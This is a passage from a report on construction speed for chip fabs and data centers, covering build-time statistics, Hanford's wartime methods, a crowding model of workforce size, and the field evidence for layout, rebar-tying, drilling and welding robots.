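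**Labor and experience.** TSMC attributed the Arizona delay to a shortage of skilled tool installers, and the timeline supports this, since Arizona fell behind during tool installation. TSMC had about 12,000 workers on the site in 2023, so the size of the workforce was not the problem. Kumamoto is in a region that has made chips for decades. Sony, a partner in the project, has a plant next door, and the contractor, Kajima, could draw on suppliers and trades that already served the industry. Kajima's crews reportedly worked around the clock.

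**Technology.** Kumamoto makes older chips, of the 12- to 28-nanometer generations. Arizona's first fab makes 4-nanometer chips, which need more process steps and more delicate tools, so installation there would have taken longer even with a Japanese workforce. The difference in chips therefore accounts for some of the 10 to 12 extra months that installation took in Arizona, but nobody outside TSMC can say how many.

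### Fab build times by country

The widest comparison of fab build times is a 2021 study by John VerWey for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. VerWey measured the time from the start of construction to production for more than 600 fabs built between 1990 and 2020.

| Place | Average build time | In months |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 days | 19 |
| South Korea | 620 days | 20 |
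| Taiwan | 654 days | 21 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 days | 23 |
| China | 701 days | 23 |
| United States | 736 days | 24 |

Over the full 30 years, the United States was only about 13% slower than Taiwan. The gap widened in the 2010s, when the American average rose to 918 days, or 30 months, while Taiwan's was about 21 months. In Exyte's newer figures, the American build time is nearly twice Taiwan's, though the two sets of figures may not cover the same stages.

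Kumamoto, which people now regard as a fast build, took 32 months from the start of construction to volume production, far longer than the older Japanese average. Fabs have grown much larger and more complicated since the 1990s, so the old average is not a fair target.

### How the builders bought their speed

**Longer hours.** Hanford's crews worked ten hours a day, at first five and a half days a week and later six. Crews at Kumamoto worked night shifts.

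**Buyers ordered materials before the design was done.** At Hanford, the prime contractor alone issued about 47,000 purchase orders. The construction volume of the Manhattan District History (1946) describes how buyers ordered structural and stainless steel far ahead of need and stored it until crews were ready. They also split orders for similar items among several suppliers, so that one late supplier would not hold up the job. Ordering early takes long-lead items off the critical path, but the builder has to pay sooner and sometimes buys the wrong thing.

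A high priority rating speeds up one project by making others wait, so it cannot speed up all of them at once. Even Hanford sometimes had to wait. Its planners considered housing workers in prefabricated huts from the start, but plywood was then too scarce, and stainless steel pipe and a crane for one of the separation plants arrived late. High-priority wartime projects are therefore good evidence of how fast one plant can be built, but much weaker evidence of how fast a whole economy could build thousands.

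**Standard designs.** DuPont used one set of plans for each type of camp building and cut the lumber at a central yard. Crews at first finished four barracks a week and soon reached ten. People could move into a barracks within seven to ten days after work on it began.

Hanford's reactors are a better example because they were much harder to get right. The D and F reactors were near copies of B. The time from the start of operation to full power fell from 131 days for B to 56 for D and 11 for F. Part of that drop came from having already solved the xenon problem on B. TSMC copies its own fabs for much the same reason.

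**Experienced crews.** Many Hanford workers lived in trailers and took their families from one war construction job to the next. Recruiters went to Alaska and Canada to hire people finishing American projects there. Pipefitters were among the scarcest workers, so the government flew in groups of them from their home states, and the Army released 198 soldiers who had the skill. Welders had to show 15 years of job references and pass a test that four out of five applicants failed.

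Hanford was short of pipefitters in 1944, much as Arizona was short of tool installers in 2023. In both cases, general laborers were easier to find than workers who could make leakproof connections.

### Why each extra worker adds less

Doubling the workforce from 500 to 1,000 people will not cut a plant's construction time from 400 days to 200, because the workers share the same stairs, cranes and stretches of ceiling, and each added person gets in the way of the others.

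In a simple model of crowding, a job takes 150,000 worker-days at full pace, when workers never get in each other's way. Each worker's pace falls linearly as the site fills up, reaching zero at 2,000 people. With n workers, each works at 1 − n/2,000 of full pace, so together they do n × (1 − n/2,000) full-pace worker-days of work a day.

| Workers on site | Pace of each worker | Work done per day | Time to finish | Worker-days paid for |
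|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 87.5% | 219 | 686 days | 171,000 |
| 500 | 75% | 375 | 400 days | 200,000 |
| 750 | 62.5% | 469 | 320 days | 240,000 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 300 days | 300,000 |

Going from 500 to 1,000 workers cuts the time by only a quarter and raises the labor bill by half. Adding workers beyond 1,000 would slow the job. The numbers are invented, and real sites do not follow a straight line, but site managers will recognize the pattern.

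The model also explains the appeal of night work. If the 1,000 workers are split into two shifts of 500, each shift works at 75% pace. Together they do the equivalent of 750 full-pace worker-days each day and finish in 200 days instead of 300, with no more total labor than 500 people would use on a single shift. In practice, night crews are somewhat slower and cost more, which reduces the saving.

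Overtime is a poorer substitute because people tire. The Business Roundtable, an association of large American companies, reported in 1980 that after about two months of 60-hour weeks, a crew would have completed less work than if it had worked 40-hour weeks throughout. The data came largely from one company's projects, so the exact break-even point is not very reliable. Hanford's experience does not settle the matter, since there was no equivalent project with shorter hours to compare it with.

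Extra workers at a remote site also need housing and food, and providing these takes some of the labor needed to build the plant. Hanford's planners expected to need 25,000 to 28,000 construction workers and ended up with 45,000. By early 1944, according to the Manhattan District history, building the camp was taking workers away from the plant. The Army responded by buying more than a thousand prefabricated huts, which freed carpenters to return to the plant.

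Keeping workers was as hard as finding them. Recruiters interviewed 262,040 applicants and hired 94,307, more than twice the number of jobs at the peak. Many of those who left had only just become familiar with the place.

Crowding can also spread beyond the site. Wei told TSMC's shareholders in June 2025 that worsening traffic around the Kumamoto plant had delayed the start of a second fab there.

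### Fast building with low productivity

Hanford's builders worked more than 126 million hours from December 1943 on, three to four times the 30 to 40 million that Exyte gives for a large modern fab. Hanford was a much larger undertaking than one fab, so the comparison doesn't measure efficiency. But the project was wasteful with labor, given its turnover, its unused water equipment and the thousands of people building barracks for one another. It was fast because the government cared about the completion date and very little about the cost.

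In the crowding model, the fastest single-shift schedule also has the lowest output per worker. Finishing a plant sooner means lower productivity and a higher cost. Most owners usually choose the cheaper, slower schedule, and the industry's productivity figures partly reflect that choice.

Flat construction productivity since 1970 therefore doesn't limit how fast a plant can be built. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in eight months in 2019, so a forecaster who expects robots to build an ordinary factory in under a year is predicting a speed that human crews have already reached.

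Building this fast everywhere would be harder, because each of the fast builds drew on a supply of skilled people, materials or goodwill that would have run out if a hundred other projects had needed it at the same time. Robots that could do a pipefitter's work would add to that supply, and they would not need barracks. They would still have to share the space at the ceiling. Faster construction also would not have settled Ford's bomber design or helped DuPont anticipate the problem with xenon.

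## Robots that mark floors and tie rebar

Long before pipefitters arrive at a new plant, ironworkers tie together the steel bars, or rebar, that reinforce its concrete, and other crews mark the finished floors to show where everything goes. Robots already do both jobs on some sites. Dusty Robotics, an American startup, makes a floor-marking robot called the FieldPrinter, and HP makes a competing robot called SitePrint. Advanced Construction Robotics (ACR), of Pittsburgh, makes TyBot, which ties rebar, and IronBot, which puts the bars in place.

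### How crews mark a floor by hand

Marking a floor, which builders call layout, means drawing the building's plan on the slab at full size. Surveyors first set control points, which are marks at precisely measured positions. A crew then reads dimensions off the drawings, measures from the control points or gridlines with a tape, and snaps a chalked string against the concrete to leave a straight line.

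The drywall crew marks the walls and door openings and may add ceiling heights and soffits, according to Dusty Robotics' *Guide to Construction Layout*. Plumbers, electricians and duct installers separately mark pipes, hangers, anchors and floor openings. Each trade normally sends two people. If one crew gets an offset wrong, every crew that measures from its line repeats the error. Chalk lines also smear underfoot and will not stick to a wet slab.

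Some crews replace the tape with a total station, a surveying instrument on a tripod that measures the direction and distance to a reflector. This equipment is harder for a robot to outperform than tape and chalk. Grahl reports in *Clark Builders’ secret to fast, accurate layout* that surveyors at Clark Builders, a Canadian contractor, typically mark 90 to 100 points an hour with a total station.

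### From the model to a printed line

An engineer first exports a floor plan from the building information model for the robot. The FieldPrinter needs one file of lines, points and text and a second file of control points, according to Diesel Progress' *FieldPrinter autonomous robot automates jobsite layout*. SitePrint takes a single drawing with separate layers for the marks to print, the obstacles to avoid and the reference points.

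On site, the operator sets up a total station and aims it at the control points. Because the file gives their coordinates, the instrument can work out its own position and which way it is facing. It then follows a reflector on the robot. If the instrument stands at (x₀, y₀) and measures a horizontal distance d at an angle θ from north, the robot is at

x = x₀ + d sin θ, y = y₀ + d cos θ.

The robot steers by these coordinates, so wheel slip does not build up into a large error. The operator picks an area on a tablet, and the robot chooses a path and prints the lines and labels in ink. An error in the angle moves a mark farther as distance increases. At 30 meters, an error of 10 arcseconds, or 1/360 of a degree, moves it by about 1.5 millimeters.

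Tracking of this kind is very accurate. In *Accurate outdoor ground truth based on total stations* (2021), researchers tracked several reflectors on one robot with instruments that the manufacturer rated as accurate to 2 millimeters. While the robot stood still, the average measured distances between reflectors were within half a millimeter of the reference values. For comparison, *A Novel Camera-to-Robot Calibration Method for Vision-Based Floor Measurements* (2026) cites an average error of 28 millimeters for an earlier robot that marked out stands at trade fairs.

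Dusty gives the FieldPrinter's accuracy as 1/16 inch (1.6 millimeters), and HP gives SitePrint's as up to 2 millimeters. *Assessment of Traditional and Robotic Approaches to Interior Construction Layout* (Caputo, Ammar and Johnson, 2024), however, reports an independent test at Virginia Tech in which SitePrint printed the same plan twice. The two prints differed by up to 6.35 millimeters (a quarter of an inch), which was also the study's tolerance for the human crew.

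Dusty now also supports a laser tracker, which does the same job more precisely, according to Construction Owners' *Dusty Robotics Enhances File-to-Field Execution with Leica AT500 Integration*. The company told RoboticsTomorrow (2025) that this tracking lets the robot print points as it drives instead of stopping at each one.

### Hours and days saved

The fullest field evidence comes from an eight-story, 350,000-square-foot medical office building in Los Angeles, where DPR Construction used a FieldPrinter for four trades. The journal *Construction Robotics* published a case study of the project in 2025. Dusty Robotics' *How Many Labor Hours Does Construction Layout Take?* (2026) summarizes the results. Layout took 824 labor hours with the robot, against 2,500 by hand, a saving of about two-thirds. But working days fell by only 18%, from 97 to 79, which works out to about 4,400 square feet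 a day with the robot and 3,600 without it.

The researchers modeled the manual figures from the contractors' own estimates, and nobody marked the same floor both by hand and by robot. Dusty and DPR both supplied data. DPR invented a layout robot in 2013 and later licensed the patent to Dusty, according to Civil + Structural Engineer.

Most of the labor saving came from having the robot mark the layouts for drywall, ducts, wiring and plumbing in one pass, which replaced a separate crew for each trade. If it had marked only drywall, the saving would have been 56%, by the study's calculation. The schedule shortened less because the robot was idle much of the time. It ran for six hours or more on only 48% of its working days because of weather, other crews' work and waiting for trades to finish. It averaged about 250 feet of line an hour, while the contractor McCarthy recorded 500 feet an hour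 on a California hospital.

Other contractors also report faster work, usually in accounts published by the robots' makers. Valley Interior Systems marked 25 to 35 feet of wall an hour by hand and 300 with SitePrint, according to a customer story reproduced in Manuals+'s *Valley Interior Systems goes from 30 to 300 linear feet of wall*. Cost savings can be much smaller than the gains in speed. Batson-Cook, another customer, cut the cost of marking interior walls at a medical center by 34%, according to HP.

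In small rooms, the robot can be slower than workers. Caputo and colleagues marked out about 100 square feet three times by each method. SitePrint averaged 39 minutes and two workers averaged 35, because the robot took 15 minutes to set up and the workers took eight. The robot marked faster once it was set up, so if setup time stayed fixed and marking time grew with area, it would be faster overall above a little over 200 square feet. Because the robot needs only one operator, it used 39 person-minutes even in the small room, compared with 70 for the two workers.

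### What the robot leaves to people

Someone still has to set the control points, sweep the slab and clear away stacked material. The total station also needs a clear line of sight to the robot, so a column or a pallet of drywall can keep the robot from marking part of the floor until the operator moves the instrument. SitePrint's sensors stop it at unexpected objects and at the edges of openings. On the Los Angeles job, material or other work blocked about 1% of each floor, and the trades marked those areas by hand.

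Preparing the model takes the most effort. The robot prints whatever is in the file, including mistakes, so the trades have to agree on one corrected plan before the robot arrives. In Los Angeles, this preparation took about five working days per floor and 204 extra hours in all, mostly engineers' time.

Builders who want speed often start before the design is complete, as DuPont did at Hanford. A floor-marking robot is less useful on such jobs because, unlike a crew, it can't work from a sketch and settle the details on the spot. It would also be less useful to the Taiwanese fab builders whose drawings have half the usual detail, unless software could fill in the rest.

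### Errors caught before anyone builds

Layout takes so little of a big project's labor that the direct savings hardly matter. A fab with ten times the floor area of the Los Angeles building and ten times the layout labor per square foot would take 250,000 hours to mark by hand, less than 1% of the 30 to 40 million hours that Exyte gives for a large fab.

Better layout could still matter if it prevents mistakes that cost far more to fix later. If a duct and a water pipe are planned for the same space, the conflict may show up on the printed floor before either is installed. If nobody notices until the duct is hanging, one trade has to take its work down and others may have to wait. Noah Bull, a project engineer at the contractor Level 5, says in Dusty Robotics' *The Cost of Rework in Construction & Strategies to Avoid It* that his team has found many plumbing and mechanical errors this way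 before framing began.

The Los Angeles study put rework at 6.4% of layout hours by hand and 0.25% with the robot, a saving of about 150 hours over 2,500 hours of layout. The manual figure came from estimates by a drywall crew, a project manager and a mechanical subcontractor. It covers only rework of the layout itself, not walls or pipes that crews would have had to move later.

Estimates of what rework costs across whole projects vary widely. The researcher Peter Love examined a contractor's records and found that rework before completion cost an average of 0.38% of contract value, according to ASCE's *How much does field rework in construction actually cost* (2026). Earlier estimates ran as high as 12.4%, but they included change orders, and robots can't prevent clients from changing the plan. On a $5 billion fab building, rework would cost $19 million at Love's rate and $620 million at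 the higher one. Bad layout causes only part of either amount. Dusty Robotics concedes in *What Causes Layout RFIs, and How Do You Prevent Them?* that any figure for layout's share of the questions crews send back to designers is an estimate, "including ours."

The schedule evidence is also thin. In a testimonial in Dusty Robotics' *Automated Layout vs. Manual Layout (Tape, String, and Chalk Line)* (2026), a Skanska superintendent credits joint layout planning, done with Dusty's robot, with finishing a project nearly three months early and saving about $3 million. The trades could have agreed on a plan without the robot, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the robot itself. McCarthy took two weeks off a five-month layout schedule on its hospital, but that brings the opening forward only if layout is on the critical path.

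By late 2026, layout robots are ready for large, open floors that several trades share. Dusty Robotics says in *The Floor Layout Robot That Prints Your Model on the Slab* that its machines have marked more than 300 million square feet in over 1,000 buildings. The company also markets them for semiconductor plants, whose floors should not be especially difficult to print on.

The closest field example is a 15,000-square-foot data center room, which the contractor Align marked in one day with two people and a robot. Dusty says the robot saved 784 hours. That equals 20 people working five eight-hour days, minus two people working one day, so Dusty appears to have used the slowest manual case, "up to a week," as its baseline. The saving was probably still large. In a fab, though, much of the pipework hangs overhead, so marking the floor is only the first step in positioning it. Some robots also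 drill the holes at the marked points.

### Tying rebar on a bridge deck

Concrete resists crushing but cracks easily when pulled, so builders embed steel bars in it to resist the pull. Ironworkers lay the bars in a grid and tie them with wire where they cross. The ties keep the bars from shifting while people walk on them and while crews pour the concrete, but they add almost nothing to the strength of the finished slab.

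TyBot ties rebar from a gantry, a frame that spans the whole deck and rolls along the rails that bridge contractors already install for placing the concrete. Cameras on a moving carriage find each crossing, and an arm reaches down, wraps the wire and twists it. The robot needs no map of the bars in advance. Two workers and a crane operator can assemble it in up to four hours, according to Global Construction Review's *Rebar tying robot set loose on big Florida highway project*, and one supervisor then watches it and reloads the wire.

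A worker ties 150 to 250 rebar crossings an hour, according to an estimate cited in Construction Dive. ACR's figures for TyBot range from an effective 800 an hour, in Inside Unmanned Systems' *That's a Rebar Wrap*, to 1,200 for the latest version, in Equipment World's *TyBot 3.0*. At a bridge job in Pennsylvania, an ACR representative told the state's transportation department that TyBot ties about 1,000 an hour, the same as six to eight workers.

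Totals from finished jobs are more useful than hourly rates because they include some of the time when the robot is stopped. The Clearwater total, reported in Global Construction Review's *Rebar tying robot sets 2022 record with 11000 ties in one day* (2022), came from the robot's best shift that year.

| Bridge | Ties | Shifts | Ties per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearwater, Florida | 11,044 | 1 | 11,044 |
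| Columbia County, Wisconsin | 17,823 | 2 | 8,900 |
| Port St. Lucie, Florida | 58,068 | 6.5 | 8,900 |

The press got these figures from ACR, but they are consistent with one another. An ordinary shift produced about 80% of the record output, or roughly what four to seven people would tie by hand. The contractor Brayman kept detailed production records on another Pennsylvania bridge, according to IronPros' *Rebar-Tying Robot Cuts Labor Hours and Work Duration on PA Bridge Replacement*. But Brayman's owner, Stephen Muck, founded ACR, so those records are not independent either.

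A machine that ties rebar as fast as six people saves time over a crew of six only when it frees those people to place bars. ACR claims that TyBot cuts the time to install a deck's rebar by at least 25%, and that adding IronBot raises the saving to as much as 50%.

IronBot lifts bundles of rebar weighing up to 5,000 pounds, carries them over the deck and lays the bars along or across it. On its first job, in Port St. Lucie, it placed about 147,000 pounds of steel. The contractor, Shelby Erectors, had expected the work to take 14 days and finished in seven, according to Global Construction Review's *Rebar robots team up to cut installation time in half*. The job shows that the two robots can work, but a single comparison with the contractor's own forecast is weak evidence that they typically halve the time.

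ACR, which reports TyBot's use by project rather than by machine, says it had been used on more than 65 projects in the United States by the time version 3.0 came out. It is a working commercial product, but still a niche one. It suits long, rectangular decks with a regular rebar grid and a slope of no more than 12%. It can also work on other flat slabs if the contractor installs rails, but on a small slab the setup can take longer than the tying.

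### Foundations, columns and walls

Much of the reinforcing steel in an industrial plant is arranged very differently from the steel in a bridge deck. A heavy foundation may have several layers of closely spaced bars, with anchor bolts and pipes running between them. The top layer hides the crossings below and blocks a robot's arm. In a column, hoops wrap around upright bars, so the arm has to reach in from the side and move around the column. Walls have the same problem, often with a wooden form close behind the steel.

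Gantry robots do well on large open decks but struggle with irregular or crowded steel, according to *Hybrid Perception and Equivariant Diffusion for Robust Multi-Node Rebar Tying* (2025). One research robot crawled over the bars instead of using a gantry, but it tended to knock loose bars out of place. Some vision methods for finding where bars cross assume that the bars lie flat. *OpenTie* (2025) notes that most of these methods need large sets of training images and do poorly on complex, changing sites.

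Better AI should help a robot recognize a crossing from an unfamiliar angle, but dense cages also need new tools because the arm has to fit between two bars. Contractors can avoid part of the difficulty by assembling a cage on the ground, where a machine can reach it from all sides, and then lifting it into place with a crane.

Rebar-tying robots are ready for flat decks but so far unproven on the dense steel of heavy industrial foundations, columns and walls. Even robots that could tie that steel would save only limited time on a fab, because tying rebar is only one job in the foundation and shell stage, which takes up less than a third of Micron's draft timetable.

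## Robots that drill anchor holes in floors and ceilings

Once the layout is done, crews drill holes in the hardened concrete for anchors, metal fasteners that grip the inside of the hole. Pipes, ducts and cable trays hang from anchors in the ceiling, and anchors in the floor hold down machines and server racks.

Large buildings can need thousands of anchor holes. If pipes, ducts and cable trays hang from one anchor every three meters, 30 kilometers of them need about 10,000 holes. One office building in Frankfurt needs about 16,000 ceiling holes just for its heating and cooling panels, according to The Construction Index's *Fischer robots at work in Frankfurt* (2026). Data centers need 1,000 to 10,000 holes for their racks, Bill Beck of the toolmaker Stanley Black & Decker says in Construction Executive's *DEWALT Unveils New Drilling Robot Designed for Data Centers* (2026). With the supports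 for overhead pipes and cables included, large projects can need tens of thousands, according to Hartford Business Journal's *Stanley Black & Decker pilots robotic drilling system for data center construction*.

### Drilling overhead by hand

To drill a ceiling hole, a worker finds the position on a drawing, marks it, climbs a ladder or rides a lift, and pushes a hammer drill upward while dust falls from the hole. Then the worker moves the ladder and starts again. *Implementation of a Robotic System for Overhead Drilling Operations* (Xu, Holgate and colleagues, 2021) reports that this took about 270 seconds per hole in a test in Dubai.

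Drilling anchor holes strains muscles and joints, and the drill's vibration and noise do further harm. Concrete dust contains silica, which scars the lungs. Workers also fall off ladders when drilling ceilings, and drilling floors keeps them bent over for hours. Andreas Wörsdörfer of Züblin, the contractor in Frankfurt, told The Construction Index that a robot cannot fall off a ladder or develop joint problems.

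### How the Jaibot works

Hilti, a toolmaker based in Liechtenstein, sells a ceiling-drilling robot called the Jaibot, which is a drill on an arm with a mobile base. According to Hilti, an engineer uploads the drilling plan from design software to the company's cloud service, and the operator loads it onto a tablet. The plan gives the location, depth and diameter of each hole. A total station, the tracking instrument that layout robots also use, then determines the robot's position.

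The operator steers the Jaibot to a spot by remote control. The robot drills every hole within reach, sucks up the dust and marks each hole to show which trade it belongs to, according to Heavy Equipment Guide's *Hilti's BIM-enabled construction jobsite robot helps contractors tackle labour shortage challenges*. The operator then drives it to the next spot. The version in Dubai drilled holes 6 to 16 millimeters wide in ceilings up to five meters high, with an accuracy of 5 millimeters. It can work up to eight hours on a charge, according to Geospatial World's *Hilti launches Jaibot, the overhead drilling robot*.

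### A Dubai tower and a Texas basement

The best field data come from a study at One Za'abeel, a pair of skyscrapers in Dubai, where a Jaibot drilled holes on floors 34 to 37 in September 2020. The results were mixed, even though two of the study's four authors worked for Hilti and the contractor, ALEC, and Hilti's staff ran the robot.

| | Seconds per hole | Holes per working day | Cost per hole |
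|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, basement test | 270 | 107 | $1.60 |
| Jaibot, basement test | 72 | 400 | $1.70 |
| Jaibot, floors 34 to 37 | 86.5 | 171 | $4.00 |

The figure of 107 holes assumes eight hours of steady work, and the $4.00 is nine days' rent divided by the 1,537 holes the robot drilled. The study also reports a faster time, 48 seconds, for the robot's basement test.

The Jaibot was about three times as fast as people while it was drilling, but about 1.6 times as fast over a whole working day, because it ran for an average of only 3.86 hours a day. The nine days of drilling were spread over 19 calendar days. Xu and colleagues blame design changes, drawings that still needed approval, and the time needed to clear the floor and move the robot. Steering around obstacles caused delays and some collisions. The robot also had to go in before the other trades, so when its drawings were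 late, the other trades couldn't start either.

About 6% of the holes failed. In some cases, the drill hit hidden rebar and stopped short. In others, the building did not match the model. The robot could not detect such mismatches and kept drilling to the plan. People then had to remeasure the failed positions and decide what to do.

Hilti has since dealt with some of these problems. According to Heavy Equipment Guide, a newer Jaibot detects pipes and beams in its way and adjusts its movements, and it can drill into walls and corrugated metal ceilings. According to liechtenstein.li, its software can also print a plan for workers who have to finish holes by hand, so Hilti evidently still expects the robot to leave some unfinished.

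A smaller pilot in Austin, Texas, went better. One operator and a Jaibot drilled 355 of 378 planned holes in 12 working hours, or about two minutes per hole (Clark, 2025, *Hilti Jaibot Pilot Summary*). Clark, the contractor's director of field engineering, says this shortened the schedule by roughly two weeks.

The robot's speed accounts for only about two working days of that saving, since people working at the Dubai crew's pace would have drilled the same 355 holes in about 27 hours. The rest came from starting earlier. A crew that transfers its layout from marks on the floor has to wait for the floor, but the Jaibot takes its positions from the total station, so it could drill the ceiling before anyone poured the ground-floor slab. This required the trades to settle their anchor positions sooner.

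### From drilling holes to setting anchors

Once a hole is drilled, people on most building sites still clean it, push in the anchor and make it grip, usually by hammering or tightening it. In Frankfurt, two robots from the German fastener maker fischer drill the holes and crews then install the anchors, according to Walls & Ceilings.

Drilling robots are further ahead in tunnels. In Austria's 20-mile Koralm railway tunnel, fischer's Baubot placed the anchors for handrails and water pipes, according to Equipment World's *Baubot Robot Breaks Guinness World Record for Most Holes Drilled* (2025). The handrails needed two anchors every 78 inches. Long stretches of identical wall with regularly spaced anchors are close to ideal for a drilling robot, as bridge decks are for robots that tie rebar. A fischer employee still supervises the machine at all times.

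The Baubot's record is 3,717 holes in 24 hours, or one every 23 seconds, but it was set in a demonstration with small holes and no other trades in the way. The Drillcorpio D3 also drills and installs anchors in walls and ceilings, according to its seller, Linkonbiz.

Hardware that can set anchors exists, but it is not yet routinely used in buildings. Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (2026) treats robotic anchor setting as a next step for data centers. Pipefitters would still have to hang the pipe even if a robot set every anchor.

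### A fleet for data center floors

In January 2026 the toolmaker DEWALT, a Stanley Black & Decker brand, and the Hong Kong startup August Robotics unveiled a floor-drilling robot, which they later named DALE. According to DEWALT (2026), it drills holes for rack stops, which keep server racks in place, and for the legs of frames that carry pipes and cables overhead.

DALE needs less help than the Jaibot because it drives itself from hole to hole. The operator uploads a file of drilling points, and several robots can divide the points among themselves. Each robot comes with a guiding station for positioning and steers around anything more than three inches tall, according to August Robotics' *Autonomous Robotic Drilling for Mission-critical Construction*. A vacuum removes the dust, and cameras check the holes. Drilling an open slab is also easier than drilling a ceiling because the robot doesn't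 have to reach past ducts.

August Robotics gives a tolerance of 1/8 inch (3.2 millimeters) for each hole's position and one degree for its tilt. A one-degree tilt moves the bottom of the larger rack holes, which are eight inches deep, by about another 1/8 inch. Equipment World's *DeWalt Launches DALE* (2026) lists drilling times of 80 seconds for a hole 3/4 inch wide and two inches deep, and 180 seconds for one 1 1/8 inches wide and eight inches deep.

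In its January release, DEWALT reported 99.97% accuracy for both location and depth over more than 90,000 holes. If that means the share of holes within tolerance, about 27 holes were outside it. The figure is not quite comparable with the Jaibot's 6% failure rate, because DALE can drill through rebar, which is one of the main causes of failed holes. An engineer still has to decide whether the slab can safely lose the bar, and a contract or a court has to settle who pays if the drill hits a cable.

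Reports of the time and money saved differ slightly:

- Oitzman (2026), in *9 weeks to 9 days*, writes that layout and drilling fell from eight or nine weeks to between seven and nine days with four robots, and that the cost per hole fell from more than $60 to around $20.
- Beck told Construction Executive that a job of seven weeks now takes seven days, and that the cost fell from $65 a hole to around $20.
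- Beck also gave $65 and $20 in Fast Company Middle East's *This simple robot could drastically speed up data center construction*, where the time fell from up to two months to a matter of days with three or four robots.

All these figures come from the companies that make the robot. Building Design+Construction's *A new downward-drilling robot helps speed data center construction* (2026) reports that the fall from $65 to $20 happened on one project. Pro Tool Reviews suspects, in *The Future is Here! DeWalt Concrete Drilling Robot Now Available*, that this project was the best of the ten.

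### Sales and results since July 2026

DEWALT put the robot on sale on July 9, 2026, as planned. Stanley Black & Decker's *Revolutionizing Construction* (2026) gave new totals that day, and EconoTimes' *DEWALT Says DALE Drilling Robot Was Named to TIME’s 2026 Best Inventions* (2026) reports that DEWALT updated them in October. A phase is one stage of a data center's construction.

| Date | Holes drilled | Phases | Weeks saved | Weeks saved per phase |
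|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 90,000 | 10 | 80 | 8.0 |
| July 2026 | 230,000 | 26 | 190 | 7.3 |
| October 2026 | 385,000 | 44 | 300 | 6.8 |

The fleet drilled about 5,800 holes a week between January and July and about 11,000 a week from July until mid-October. The robot is clearly in regular use, but these totals don't show how much of the growth came from new customers and how much from the technology company that hosted the pilot.

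The average saving has fallen because the 18 phases added after July saved only about six weeks each. The October accuracy figure was also vaguer, at "above 99%". That may just be loose wording, but on 385,000 holes it would allow thousands of misses.

An independent test of the robot would help. In January, Tyler Williams of DPR Construction, the largest data center contractor in the United States, told Fast Company that DPR would prioritize testing it in 2026. DPR had published no results by early December.

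### Checking the 80 weeks

DEWALT first reported saving 80 weeks over ten phases, or eight weeks a phase. That is consistent with the claimed drop from nine weeks to nine days, which saves 7.7 weeks. A drop from seven weeks to seven days saves six weeks, close to the average for the phases added after July.

The robots are also fast enough. The 90,000 holes are split over ten phases, or 9,000 per phase. At 80 to 180 seconds each, these take 200 to 450 robot-hours to drill, or 50 to 113 hours with four robots. A week has 168 hours, so four robots working around the clock could finish a phase within a week even if they were idle a third of the time. If they worked only eight hours a day, they could finish in nine days as long as about two-thirds of the holes were the smaller kind.

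The hand-drilling time is harder to check because it depends on the size of the crew, which DEWALT's January and July releases do not give. Figures reported by Oitzman allow a rough estimate. The companies said the robots had freed up 21,000 hours of labor in their first six months, and the fleet had drilled 108,000 holes by late January. That is about 12 minutes of labor per hole, or more if some of the holes were drilled after those six months. At 12 minutes each, 9,000 holes would take 1,800 hours, or nine weeks for five people working 40 hours a week.

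Five people is a small crew for the floor of a large data center. Ten could probably work there without getting in each other's way, and they would finish in about four and a half weeks. The robots would save a little over three weeks compared with ten people, rather than the nearly eight they save compared with five. An owner who cared mainly about speed would have hired the larger crew if the workers were available. Where they are not, it is fair to compare the robots with the five-person crew.

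The $65 cost per hole seems high for 12 minutes of work. It works out to $325 an hour, far more than a driller earns. The price may include layout, equipment, supervision and redrilling, or it may come from an unusually expensive job. Pro Tool Reviews calculates that saving the full $45 on every hole would come to about $400,000 a project. That would help a contractor, but it is small compared with the price of a large data center.

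### Does the data center open sooner?

Saving eight weeks of drilling brings the opening forward by eight weeks only if drilling is on the critical path the whole time. Beck says it is, telling Fast Company that builders "can't move to the next stage of construction until this is done." Data Center Frontier agrees, reporting that late or misplaced holes delay racks, power distribution, cable trays, cooling and finally commissioning.

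A builder can install the first rack once its own holes are drilled, without waiting for all 9,000. If people drill the floor in nine sections, one a week, the next crew can start on the first section in week two. As long as that crew needs at least a week for each section, drilling delays it by only one week. Robots that finish the whole floor in nine days would then save it less than a week.

Some builders must already work this way. xAI turned an old factory into its Colossus data center in 122 days, or about 17 weeks, and is unlikely to have spent nine of those weeks waiting for drilling.

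Late equipment, such as transformers, cooling equipment or chips for a data center, can also cancel the saving, as in the five-task factory described earlier.

Taken together, DEWALT's figures suggest that the company added up the weeks saved on drilling, not the weeks by which data centers opened early. DEWALT named no sites and gave no opening dates in its January and July releases. The 80 weeks are therefore good evidence that the robots shorten drilling, but only an upper limit on how much sooner the buildings opened. The true gain probably ranges from nothing on some phases to several weeks on others.

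Nine weeks is about 9% of a 24-month plant build, so by the speed-up formula, even instant drilling could save no more than that. Drilling a million holes at 12 minutes each would take 200,000 hours, less than 1% of Exyte's total labor for a large fab. Installing what hangs from the anchors takes far more work, especially the pipes, whose joints workers must weld.

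## Automated welding of pipelines, steel frames and process piping

Welders and pipefitters are among the workers that chip-plant builders have the most trouble finding. Machines already do part of their work on long-distance pipelines, the steel frames of some Japanese buildings, and the thin stainless tubes that carry gases and chemicals around a plant.

### What a field weld demands

Workers make a field weld on site, with the joint in its final position. In a shop, a machine can turn a pipe so that the welder always works from above. On site the pipe stays fixed, so the welder has to work all the way around it, including from underneath.

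The job starts with fit-up. A crew cuts the edges, usually at a slant so that they form a groove, then cleans them and lines up the two pieces with the right gap between them. If one pipe is slightly oval, its edge will stand higher than the other pipe's in places, and the weld may not join them fully. Thick or strong steel often needs preheating so that the weld cools slowly and hydrogen can escape before it cracks the metal.

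The welder then fills the groove in layers, called passes. The root pass joins the bottom edges, fill passes build up the metal, and the cap closes the top. The contractor Farmer & Irwin used three passes on ordinary steel pipe, according to The Fabricator's *Blasting the bottleneck blues*. Thick columns need many more passes. Many welding methods also leave a glassy crust called slag, which someone has to chip off each pass before the next one.

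An inspector checks the surface of a weld and uses X-rays or ultrasound to look for cracks and pores inside. If the weld fails, a welder grinds out the bad part and fills it again, and the inspector inspects it again. The repair rate is the share of welds that need this repair.

### Why faster welding saves so little

Deposition rate is the weight of metal a welder lays down per hour of actual welding. Arc-on time is the share of the shift that the welder spends laying down metal.

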